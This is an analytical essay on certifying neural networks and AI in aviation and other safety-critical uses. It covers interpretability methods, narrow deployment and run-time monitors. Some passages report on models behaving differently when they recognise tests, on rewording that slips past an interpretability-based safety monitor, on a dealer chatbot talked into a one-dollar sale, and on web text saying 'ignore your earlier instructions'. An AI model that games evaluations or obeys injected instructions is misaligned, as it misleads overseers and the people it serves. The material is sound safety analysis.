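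The examiner can conclude much more than that because people have so much in common. Someone who recovers smoothly from an engine failure and a stall will probably not mistake a cloud for a runway, so the examiner doesn't need to test for it. The record of earlier pilots is also evidence about new ones, because they are all human and trained in much the same way. Fatal accidents on airliners now occur roughly once in ten million flight hours from all causes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that prior evidence about programs is hard to use because nobody can measure how similar a new program is to the old ones. That difficulty is much smaller for people.

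Several researchers have proposed licensing machines. In 2016 David Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, set out a framework for "evidence-based licensure" of military systems that adapt as they operate. In 2025 Eric Bressman and colleagues suggested that authorities might license clinical AI somewhat as they license doctors, since the rules for medical devices assume a narrower use. Both proposals address generality by examining the system and increasing its responsibility over time, instead of requiring a complete specification.

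The main reply is that an examination designed for people tests a sample of skills, and examiners infer the rest from what is typical of people. Models have a different pattern of strengths. Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, yet it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. People make such mistakes too, but examiners have a good idea of which mistakes tend to occur together in a person. Developers can also train a model on material that resembles the examination. Cotra raises this problem for alignment tests, where it is hard to tell whether training has improved the model or taught it to game the benchmark.

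Copying a model makes the consequences of its errors worse. If one pilot in a thousand misunderstands a warning light, few cockpits are affected, and the pilot usually sits beside a colleague who doesn't make the same mistake. If a model responds wrongly to the light, every aircraft that uses the model has the same fault at once, and a second copy is a poor check on the first. A retrained model is also a new candidate for certification, whereas a pilot who comes back from a refresher course is recognisably the same person.

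Supporters of licensing can argue that a model can be tested in ways a human pilot cannot. An examiner can put a frozen model through a million simulated emergencies, repeat any of them exactly, and know that the copy that flies is identical to the one tested. The model's examination could therefore be far longer than a pilot's. The simulator's limits would still apply, however, and for catastrophic failure conditions the examination would need billions of representative hours.

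California already treats Waymo quite like a driver with a conditional licence. The DMV permits it to drive on certain roads, withdraws part of that permission after bad driving, and asks for a demonstration before restoring it. This works because the department knows what a driver must be able to do. An examiner licensing a general language model would first have to choose which of its tasks to test.

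## Whether interpretability could stand in for a readable design

Interpretability methods aim to explain how a model's internals produce its outputs. If they worked well enough, an applicant could submit an explanation of a model, as an autopilot's maker submits readable control laws. The examiner would then not have to judge the model from a sample of its answers.

### What an explanation would have to do

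An authority gives certification credit for an activity when it accepts the result as evidence that the product meets a requirement. Reading the pitch-hold law deserves credit because the equation is what the computer runs, leaves nothing out, and gives the elevator command for inputs that nobody has tried. An explanation of a network would have to match it in three ways:

- Faithfulness: it describes what the network really computes, not a plausible alternative.
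- Coverage: it accounts for all the behaviour that matters for safety, including behaviour nobody asked for.
- Prediction: it lets an engineer work out what the network will do on inputs outside the tests.

These tests are not official, but each corresponds to something certifiers already do with a design. An explanation can easily pass one and fail another. For example, "the network relies on white stripes" might be faithful for most runway pictures but leave out the parked aircraft that the network uses when snow hides the stripes.

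### EASA's two audiences

EASA's 2024 concept paper separates the explanations that specialists such as engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need from those that users need. It sets nine objectives for the specialists' explanations, which should strengthen the link between input and output, help to find bias left in the trained model, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviours. That claim needs coverage, and EASA lists some methods as illustrations but leaves applicants to find ones that provide it.

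Several of the nine objectives need no insight into the network. They require the system to report how confident it is, check that its inputs are within the operational design domain, and record enough data for an investigator to reconstruct what happened. If the network is frozen, an investigator can replay the recorded images exactly, then change one thing at a time to see what affected the output.

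EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite and does not offer explanations as a replacement for it, although it concedes that the W-shaped process may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough. In their joint project, Cima and colleagues set out to identify which gaps, "if any", explanation methods could fill in learning assurance.

EASA asks for no special explanations for pilots and air traffic controllers when a system only improves what they can see. When a system recommends a diversion airport, though, the pilot should be able to use the explanation to judge whether the advice is appropriate. Suppose the display gives three reasons: a long enough runway, wind within limits and 40 minutes of fuel left on arrival. The pilot can check all three, so the explanation is useful even if the network reached its answer in some other way. A certifier needs more, because the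 certificate covers future flights.

### Heat maps

One of EASA's examples is the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of a picture that most affected the network's answer. A simple way to make one is to calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output.

The two-unit network from the section on collision avoidance outputs max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), which is the absolute value of *x*. A heat map would correctly show that at *x* = 0.5 the output rises at the same rate as *x*. But an engineer who treated that as a rule would predict an output of −0.5 at *x* = −0.5, where the network gives 0.5. The same calculation for the pitch-hold law gives K1 and −K2, which are right for every input, whereas the result for a network holds only until one of its units switches on or off.

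Some heat maps are not faithful to the network even for a single picture. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same map. Those maps depended mainly on the picture, since randomizing the weights had erased what the network had learned.

Heat maps are still useful for deciding what to test. If the map for a runway detector highlights a row of parked aircraft, engineers can edit the aircraft out and see whether the detector's output changes. The authority would give credit for the test, not the map, because even a thousand maps with nothing odd in them would be little evidence of how the detector will handle the next picture.

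### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. An explanation that agreed with the black box on every input could replace it. A simpler explanation that sometimes disagrees is wrong about those inputs, and the user may not know which they are.

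Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It has three short rules based on age, sex and number of earlier offences, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use. A model like this passes all three tests because its rules are the explanation for its predictions.

Rudin's case is strongest when the inputs have a meaning on their own, as age and airspeed do but single pixels don't. Her group has built image networks that classify a bird, for instance, by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples. People can see which examples the network used, but an ordinary neural network still computes how similar the parts are, so some of the opacity remains.

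In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models more readable by removing most of their connections. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

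One circuit needs only nine connections to determine whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Another determines whether a list should close with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a nested list.

That explanation predicts that the model will go wrong on long lists. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets among its first 10 pieces of text, an average of 0.2. After 40 pieces, with no more opening brackets, the average is 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a simple list with one bracket among 10 pieces. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction and found that long lists did cause errors, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

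This is the kind of prediction a certifier wants. The circuit also passes a fairly strict test of faithfulness, because the model still does the task when researchers freeze everything outside the circuit, and does much worse when they remove the circuit. The weak point is coverage, since the researchers worked through only three circuits by hand, at about a day each, and a model that writes Python has many more behaviors to explain.

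Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models, and had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports some progress on readable models but no sign that they will become efficient enough for frontier systems.

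### Features and circuits in ordinary networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer networks that nobody designed to be readable. Its main obstacle is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. A single unit may therefore respond to several unrelated concepts.

A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the original network's internal activity from a few active "features". People or other AI models then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 percent of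 them. Researchers can also trace how features interact. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

An engineer who reads these features is looking at the second network, so the reading is accurate only to the extent that the second network matches the first. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on small models from five open-weight families. In one example, slightly rewording a sentence about growing a pathogen changed its features to ones about workplace culture. A safety monitor that relied on these features would have blocked the original sentence and passed the reworded one.

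They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence. When they replaced one word with a synonym, roughly 11 to 18 of the features stayed in the top 20 on average, depending on the model. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 5 to 14 did.

Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21 percent of the single-synonym changes, and in those cases a faithful explanation should have changed too. Ladner and Althoff therefore measured the mismatch directly and used a solver to put an upper limit on it for whole sets of rewordings. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 cut that limit by about 90 percent. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would survive every rewording in the set.

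### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a network works to prove a minimum for its accuracy. They judged the explanation by how short the proof was and how high a minimum it gave.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" reports on 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The simplest way to prove a network's exact accuracy is to run it on all of them and count the right answers. This requires no understanding of how the network works, but each extra number in the list makes the proof at least 64 times longer.

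The researchers found from the weights that the networks first attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and then copy whatever they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This makes a shorter proof possible. With the list 5, 12, 40, 23, for example, the network's output is partly a weighted average of what it copies from each number, so a mixture of 5 and 12 can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two could alone. If the network answers correctly on every list made from 40, 23 and 5, and on every list made from 40, 23 and 12, with 40 still the largest and 23 still last, it must also be right about the original. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order for each.

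An even shorter proof uses the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on how large the number is. The full attention table has 64 × 64 entries, but its rows are nearly identical, so one list of 64 values can replace most of it.

| Proof | Calculations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
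| Also simplify how attention works | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for combining errors | 2.1 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But it can't rule out 790,000 errors, whereas the networks actually get only about 13,000 lists wrong on average.

The bottom two rows show how knowledge of structure tightens a guarantee. Suppose a proof has to find the lowest possible value of *y* + (−*y*), where *y* lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always zero, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0 − 10 = −10. Gross and colleagues avoided some errors of this kind by grouping the parts that vary with the same number.

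Wherever the explanation left something out, the proof had to assume that the missing part did as much harm as possible. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, they usually add up to about 10, but a proof that uses no information about their signs must allow for 100. When the researchers simplified several of the network's matrices separately, the errors compounded so badly that the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out.

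Compact proofs handle faithfulness well, because a bad explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. They also cover every possible input. But a guarantee of average accuracy doesn't identify the inputs that fail, and people had to specify the right answer and the frequency of each list. That was easy for this task, because the reference function returns the largest number and they treated every list as equally likely.

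### Larger models and much smaller ones

Later work has extended the method to other exactly defined tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a network that adds numbers the way hours add on a clock, and gives a formal proof for a part of it that earlier researchers had left unexplained. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) covers a broader family of such operations, and its more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee without a longer proof.

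In all these cases, people had to write the proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate one automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers. The paper tests the approach on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. It obtains a meaningful guarantee for individual parts of the model but not for the whole, because the error terms were too large.

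In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to predict the behaviour of AI systems, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC counts a network as explained only if someone can calculate its accuracy from its structure, without running it on examples.

The researchers did this for a network with 10 weights that picks out the smaller of two numbers. Its output follows a different simple formula in each of a few regions. In two of the regions, two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000, which gives a calculated error rate of around 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Interpretability did recover a readable design in this case, since ARC could then write down a version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1, that never makes a mistake.

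ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights. The next network it studied closely has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 units do and used the idea to build a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to the ones they had designed, so the handmade network doesn't explain the trained one. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still presented these models as unsolved puzzles in August 2026.

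Solvers can already check ACAS Xu networks with about 30 times as many weights as ARC's unsolved example. So for a network with few inputs, a solver is currently a better way to get certification credit than an explanation.

### Amodei's hope and Nanda's doubts

In April 2025 Amodei predicted that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Developers would scan a model for a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power, then try to correct them and scan it again. He gave Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. His evidence included an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He also thinks that opacity keeps AI out of safety-critical work, because nobody can fully set limits on its errors.

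Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied in May with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had once thought that interpretability might be the only reliable way to detect a deceptive model. He now expected neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour to become highly reliable without a breakthrough, and recommended combining several imperfect methods. One of his main reasons is that deception is hard to rule out. Researchers who find no sign of it may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent.

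A commenter on the essay estimated that existing explanations account for only 20 to 50 percent of the small parts of models that they address. Another suggested that anyone who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run that part and discard the rest. This is close to Rudin's argument, and ARC did something like it with its smallest networks. Someone warned in reply that the understood part might still carry over things nobody had noticed, and that many pieces that each make sense alone could combine in unexpected ways.

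In an interview later in 2025, Nanda said he saw no realistic world in which researchers understood enough to provide "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability" (quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). By December his team had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer networks. Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders still made significant errors that showed no sign of going away. The team had also expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

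The team's best example of a practical success came from Anthropic. In the company's usual alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity that accompanied this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had found the pattern by comparing only two prompts, and they understood little else about the model's internal workings.

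An authority would want to know about a result like this because it removes credit that the model had seemed to earn. The result doesn't justify giving credit, because a method that can reveal a fault with a single success would have to cover everything to rule one out. The intervention also only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8 percent isn't an upper limit, and interventions of this kind can have side effects.

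Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that real understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* added that nobody could have planned the most important scientific discoveries around their uses, so a team that insists on practical results may miss discoveries like these. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides are partly right but are missing something.

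Nanda's doubts fit the measured results better so far. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, still lists turning technical progress into tools for policy and governance as unsolved. Amodei's timetable runs to 2030 at the earliest, though, and even complete success on his terms would not be enough for some purposes. A scan that finds most problems would be very valuable to a developer, but an authority approving a level A function has to be confident that no dangerous problem remains.

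### If someone understood a network completely

ARC's research agenda gives a convenient way to separate what understanding would provide from what it would not. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the quantity that it wants to estimate as

chance of catastrophe = average of *C*(*M*(*x*)) over inputs *x* drawn from *D*

Here *M* is the model, *C* is a detector for catastrophic outputs, and *D* describes how often each input occurs. Even with a complete understanding of *M*, someone would still have to define *C*, which is a kind of requirement, and find out *D*, which is the pattern of use.

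Suppose researchers fully decoded a runway detector and found this rule: "Use the two longest white edges that converge. If their contrast with the pavement is below 10 percent, use the longest row of bright objects instead." Engineers could accept the first sentence and reject the second. They could write the accepted part as a detailed requirement and trace it to the weights, as with the 1,040-foot rule in the small decision tree. This would restore much of the traceability that training destroyed. But software that engineers can read line by line can still have wrong requirements, as Boeing's MCAS did. The engineers would need their own knowledge of runways to decide whether 10 percent was the right limit.

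Engineers could also use the rule to decide what to measure in the environment. They would know that contrast and rows of bright objects matter and that the shape of the clouds doesn't. They could then survey airports to find out how often low contrast and a misleading row occur together. If they occurred together on one landing in 20,000, the network would use the wrong cue at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per landing. Engineers couldn't work out this rate from the rule alone, and it could change if airports began to install a new kind of light.

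For a general language model, the gap is wider, because no one can write *C* for "a good legal summary" and *D* changes from week to week. The exception is a prohibition that someone can state exactly. If researchers could prove from a model's internals that no input would make it reveal a particular secret key, that guarantee would hold however the model was used, just as the limit on an autopilot's authority holds in any environment.

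## Whether narrow deployment could stand in for a bounded task

An applicant who can't explain a model may still be able to restrict what it does. The bounded task was half of the autopilot precedent, and engineers can bound a task without understanding a model's weights. But engineers call several different arrangements "narrow", and some restrict the task much more firmly than others.

### Four kinds of narrowness

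Suppose a company wants to sell an aid that recommends a diversion airport when a passenger falls ill. It could:

- train a network for this task alone, which takes in the aircraft's position, weight, fuel and weather and gives a score to each airport in a database;
- instruct a general language model to recommend diversion airports and do nothing else;
- pass the general model's answers through conventional software, which accepts only an airport that is open, within range and in the database;
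- let the aircraft follow the advice automatically, but under run-time assurance, an architecture in which a simpler, assured monitor can override a less trusted component.

| Kind of narrowness | What enforces the bound | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained for one task | The form of its inputs and outputs | A wrong score, or a score based on conditions it never met in training |
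| General model with an instruction | The model's own compliance | Anything the model is able to output |
| General model behind conventional software | The software that checks its answers | A poor choice among the permitted answers |
| Model under run-time assurance | The monitor and a backup | An error that the monitor misses or catches too late |

The network trained for one task can't draft a contract, because it only outputs scores. But limiting its outputs doesn't restrict the environment it operates in, and it will still score airports when a fuel gauge is faulty. Someone has to restrict the environment separately, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

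Analysts can go through the scores or the permitted airports and assess how the worst one would affect the flight. If only an instruction limits the model, they would first have to assume that the model follows it.

### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

The first networks to get through an aviation authority's process were trained for one task. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, a compact neural network does the job of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose the function because its criticality was low (level D). The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion and normally needs permission from air traffic control to change altitude anyway, so a bad suggestion would probably do little more than waste fuel.

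The FAA had no general rules for neural networks, so it used an issue paper, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to show compliance on an unusual point. Collins first submitted a white paper with three kinds of information:

- the network's design, intended use and operational design domain;
- the sources of the training data and the way Collins had trained the network;
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

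The two sides then agreed on a method of compliance that covers this function under several of the FAA's technical standard orders. The FAA did not reduce the assurance it required for the network, even though the network was a small part of a larger program. Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel described by Evans that reaching this point took more than a year of direct work with the agency.

Ford also said that the function was not a new capability and that the goal was to test the certification path itself. This made it a very favourable case. Engineers can presumably use the older algorithm as a reference function and compare the network with it on as many simulated flights as they like. An issue paper also applies only to its own project. Another company could learn from the evidence Collins supplied, but would need its own agreement for a network that finds runways.

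### Embraer's runway-overrun alert

On December 29, 2025, ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation authority, announced a special condition for AI in aircraft. Authorities write special conditions when a product has new features that existing rules don't cover. This one came with the approval of Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS), which warns pilots when the airplane may not be able to stop on the runway. The system uses frozen multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of layered neural network. ANAC said these networks calculate quickly and accurately with little memory or processing.

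ANAC describes the system as "AI – Level 1", meaning that it only warns the pilot and never moves the controls. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's similar levels cover assistance to people (level 1), teams of humans and AI (level 2) and advanced automation (level 3). These levels describe how much the AI does by itself and are separate from development assurance levels. ANAC did not announce the assurance level of Embraer's networks.

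It also did not announce whether they copy a reference function, but they probably do. Airbus has offered a system that does the same job since 2009, and the basic physics is simple. An airplane that touches down at speed *v* and slows at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 130 knots and 2 metres per second squared, that is about 1,120 metres. On a slippery runway that allows only 1.5 metres per second squared, it is about 1,490 metres. A full calculation also includes the distance in the air, the brakes, the reverse thrust and the slope, so a fast approximation is attractive. *Neural Network Applications in Aircraft Performance Functions* tests networks as replacements for the aerodynamics and propulsion parts of such a calculation.

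An Embraer patent, *Landing distance monitor* (Marques, 2019), offers similar evidence. It describes a neural network that continually calculates the remaining runway distance and triggers an alert when it is too short. The patent may not match the certified product, but it lists eight possible inputs, including weight, airspeed, wind and runway condition. With 10 levels for each input, there are 100 million combinations, and a computer making a million comparisons a second could check them in under two minutes. With 100 levels each, the check would take more than 300 years, so engineers would need to use finer steps only where the output changes quickly, or use a solver to check the values between steps.

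Even a perfect copy of the calculation could give a wrong warning. If the airport reports that the runway is wet but part of it is icy, the network and the original calculation will both give a stopping distance that is too short.

Embraer announced on July 17, 2026 that EASA had certified ROAAS for its E2 family of airliners, as Cardoso (2026) reported in *Embraer E2 recebe certificação para alerta de excursão de pista na Europa*. It is uncertain whether the version EASA certified contains the networks. Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) refers to "Embraer-developed algorithms", and Donald's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* to "predictive algorithms", but none of the three articles mentions neural networks. However, Dubois had reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA's first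 AI applications might be in runway-overrun alerts. If Embraer kept the same design for Europe, this was probably one of EASA's first approvals of a neural network on an airliner.

Both systems only advise, so the pilot is the safeguard against a wrong answer. MCAS gives some reason to doubt that safeguard. A pilot has time to reject a strange cruising level, but a missed overrun warning is harder to notice because nothing happens, and a crew that relies on the alert may brake later than it would without one. The alert is still a gain if crews fly the approach as carefully as before, since a missed warning then leaves them no worse off than having no alert.

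### How run-time assurance works

When a model acts by itself, a monitor has to take over the pilot's part. The usual design has four steps:

1. The model proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks the action, or the state of the aircraft, against a boundary.
3. If the check passes, a switch lets the action through. Otherwise it hands control to a backup.
4. The backup, which is simple and thoroughly assured, brings the aircraft to a safe state.

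The American F-16 fighter has carried a similar system since 2014, but there the untrusted component is the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the airplane's path over a stored terrain map. If the pilot has fainted or lost track of the ground, the system rolls the airplane upright and pulls up at almost the last moment.

The boundary is easy to estimate. An airplane sinking at 100 metres per second that can accelerate upwards at 4 g needs about 130 metres to stop its descent. If it must first spend a second rolling upright, it loses another 100 metres. The monitor must therefore act at least 230 metres above the ground, whether a fainting pilot or a faulty neural network caused the dive.

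Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation wants machine learning to operate inside such guardrails, which detect a failed model, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode. He told Evans's panel that Joby's autonomy software uses machine learning for only three functions (navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness) and classical methods for the rest.

Run-time assurance could also lower the level a network has to meet. ARP4754, the general standard for aircraft systems, lets engineers develop one part of a level A function to level C if an independent part at level A protects against its errors. Level C is the highest level the draft standard for learned systems covers, so in principle a network could contribute to a function whose failure would be catastrophic. EASA allows no reduction simply because a network sits inside a larger system, so an applicant would at least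 have to show that the monitor is independent and catches the network's errors.

### One in ten million

Adding a monitor appears to make undetected errors very rare. Suppose a runway detector gives a wrong answer on one image in a thousand, and its monitor would miss a wrong answer on one image in ten thousand. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected error in ten million images.

The multiplication is valid only if the monitor's misses are independent of the detector's errors. The general formula is

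P(undetected error) = P(error) × P(miss, given an error)

The second factor has to describe the images on which the detector actually goes wrong. Suppose 1 percent of images have low sun in the lens. On these, the detector is wrong 9 percent of the time and the monitor would miss an error 0.9 percent of the time. On all other images, the figures are 0.01 percent and 0.001 percent. The overall averages are still almost exactly one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. Even if misses and errors are independent within each group, the rate of undetected errors is now

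0.01 × 0.09 × 0.009 + 0.99 × 0.0001 × 0.00001 ≈ 8.1 × 10⁻⁶

This is 81 times worse than the simple product, only because the same lighting impairs both components. In the worst case, the detector gets every image wrong that the monitor fails on.

| How misses and errors coincide | Undetected errors per image | Per hour, at one image a second |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10 million | 0.00036 |
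| Mostly in the same 1 percent of images | 1 in 123,000 | 0.03 |
| Every miss falls on an error | 1 in 10,000 | 0.36 |

Even the first row is too high for a major failure condition, if one undetected error is enough to cause it.

Testing the two components separately doesn't show which row applies. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in ten thousand of the detector's errors, engineers need about 30,000 errors, and the monitor must catch them all. If the detector makes one error per thousand images, they would have to label about 30 million images to find that many. Testing the detector and monitor together, to show fewer than one undetected error in ten million images, would also take about 30 million images. So the monitor makes the system safer, but it does not reduce the testing needed unless engineers have another reason to trust it.

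Certifiers can analyse the F-16's boundary, so it gives them a basis for assurance. Christensen and colleagues' safety nets, which store a correction for every known error of a collision-avoidance network, provide another. A second neural network trained on the same pictures as the first provides very little assurance.

False alarms also matter. If the monitor rejects one correct answer in a thousand, it will interrupt a good landing system 3.6 times an hour, in addition to catching 3.6 real errors. Engineers could make it wait for three rejections in a row before it intervenes. At 130 knots, the airplane would travel about 130 metres between the first rejection and the third, which is acceptable on a long approach but perhaps not when it is just above the runway. The backup also has to be safe at the moment it takes over. Breaking off a landing is routine at a height of 100 metres but much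 riskier after the wheels have touched down.

### When the monitor is harder to build than the function

Many answers are easier to check than to find. A planner may search through thousands of routes around a storm, while the monitor only has to confirm that the chosen route clears the mountains and leaves enough fuel. Engineers can define both conditions exactly and check them with a terrain map and a fuel gauge.

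A runway detector is harder to monitor, because a monitor can't confirm the runway's position without finding the runway itself. One approach is to use the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, which is the subject of *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System (2025)*. That estimate is also learned, so engineers have to show that it is high on unfamiliar images that the network gets wrong.

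Geometry provides a partial check that needs no training. Suppose the network reports where the four corners of the runway are in the image, which makes eight coordinates. If the runway's dimensions are known, these coordinates depend on only six numbers, three for the camera's position and three for its orientation, which leaves two spare equations. If no camera position and orientation fit the reported corners, at least one corner must be wrong. But if the network has located the neighboring parallel runway instead, and it is the same size, the corners will still fit.

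A satellite receiver accurate to 10 metres would reveal that mistake if the runways were 200 metres apart, but it couldn't confirm that the network is right to within 2 metres. If the receiver were that accurate, there would be less need for the network. An independent sensor is most useful when it can rule out the dangerous errors but is too coarse to do the network's job.

A monitor for obstacle detection may have to be better than the network it checks. Durand's team has shown an aircraft that stops by itself when something unexpected is on the taxiway. If the network missed a vehicle, the monitor would have to detect it, and engineers who had a monitor that could do this reliably would use it as the detector. They could add radar, which fails in different conditions from a camera, but a radar that gave enough protection by itself would also make the network less necessary.

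Language tasks are even harder to monitor. Conventional software can check that every sum of money in a contract summary also appears in the contract, but checking that the summary leaves out nothing important requires understanding the contract and knowing why the reader wants the summary. For most of what a general model does, there is also no simple action, like pulling up, that is always safe. Withholding the answer comes closest. This is harmless for a summary, but it can harm someone asking what to do about a poisoning.

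### General models in narrow roles

Medicine has an early example of a broad model cleared for a narrow use. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a program that flags CT scans with suspected rib fractures so that a radiologist can read them sooner. Its maker, Aidoc, built it on a foundation model for medical scans. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses.

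The breadth of the underlying model hardly affects how a regulator can test such a program. Experts label a set of scans, and testers count how many fractures the program flags and how many healthy scans it doesn't flag. The radiologist still reads the scans it doesn't flag. But adapting the model gave it a single output, so in use it has much in common with a network trained for one task. This example is weaker evidence about language models, which keep their full range of outputs unless something else restricts them.

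Suppose a company wants an AI to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. To keep the risk low, the company lets it choose only from a short list of creams and gels.

If conventional software enforces the list, the list limits harm in the same way whether the AI is a general language model or a network trained only on acne. If the list is only part of the model's instructions, it is a much weaker safeguard. A patient would not see the difference, but a certifier should first ask how the list is enforced.

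Software can easily restrict a language model to a list of drugs by setting the probability of anything off the list to zero and rescaling the rest. Suppose the model gives a 50 percent probability to adapalene, 20 percent to benzoyl peroxide and 30 percent to isotretinoin, an oral drug that can cause severe birth defects. If isotretinoin is off the list, the model chooses adapalene 71 percent of the time and benzoyl peroxide 29 percent, and it can't prescribe isotretinoin however a patient words the request.

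But the model still has to choose an answer from the list. If the rash isn't acne, both remaining answers are wrong, so the list needs an entry such as "refer to a doctor", and the model has to pick that entry in the right cases. A permitted cream may also be unsuitable for a particular patient. The software limits how bad a mistake can be, but testing is still needed to measure how often the model makes one.

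Physicians could do some of that testing by reviewing the first prescriptions. If they find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate is probably below 3 percent, and if they find none in the first 500, it is probably below 0.6 percent, provided that later patients resemble the early ones. Those limits would be alarmingly high for a drug that can kill, but they are more reasonable for creams. The list and the review would therefore work well together, because the list makes the remaining errors mild enough for a few hundred cases to be useful evidence.

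The list could be longer for an AI that only renews prescriptions, because each renewal starts from a doctor's earlier decision that this patient should take this drug.

### An instruction and a servo limit

In December 2023, a visitor persuaded the chatbot on a California car dealer's website to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The dealer had meant the chatbot to help customers, but its instructions did not keep it to that task. The dealer lost no car because the chatbot was not connected to anything that could complete a sale.

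Newer models often work as agents that browse websites, fill in forms and run programs, so they have more than one way to reach a goal.

A servo that can move an aircraft's elevator by only one degree has no means of finding another way to move it. But an agent blocked from a web page may try a different address, and it can use any route the designers forgot to block. Cutting off the agent's internet access altogether is closer to limiting the servo.

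An instruction is weaker still, because the model has to interpret it. An instructed model also has no independent limiter. The same weights process the instruction, the user's request and any web page the model reads, so whatever makes the model misjudge the task can also make it misjudge the limit. A web page can contain text such as "ignore your earlier instructions", and nothing outside the model controls which text it follows.

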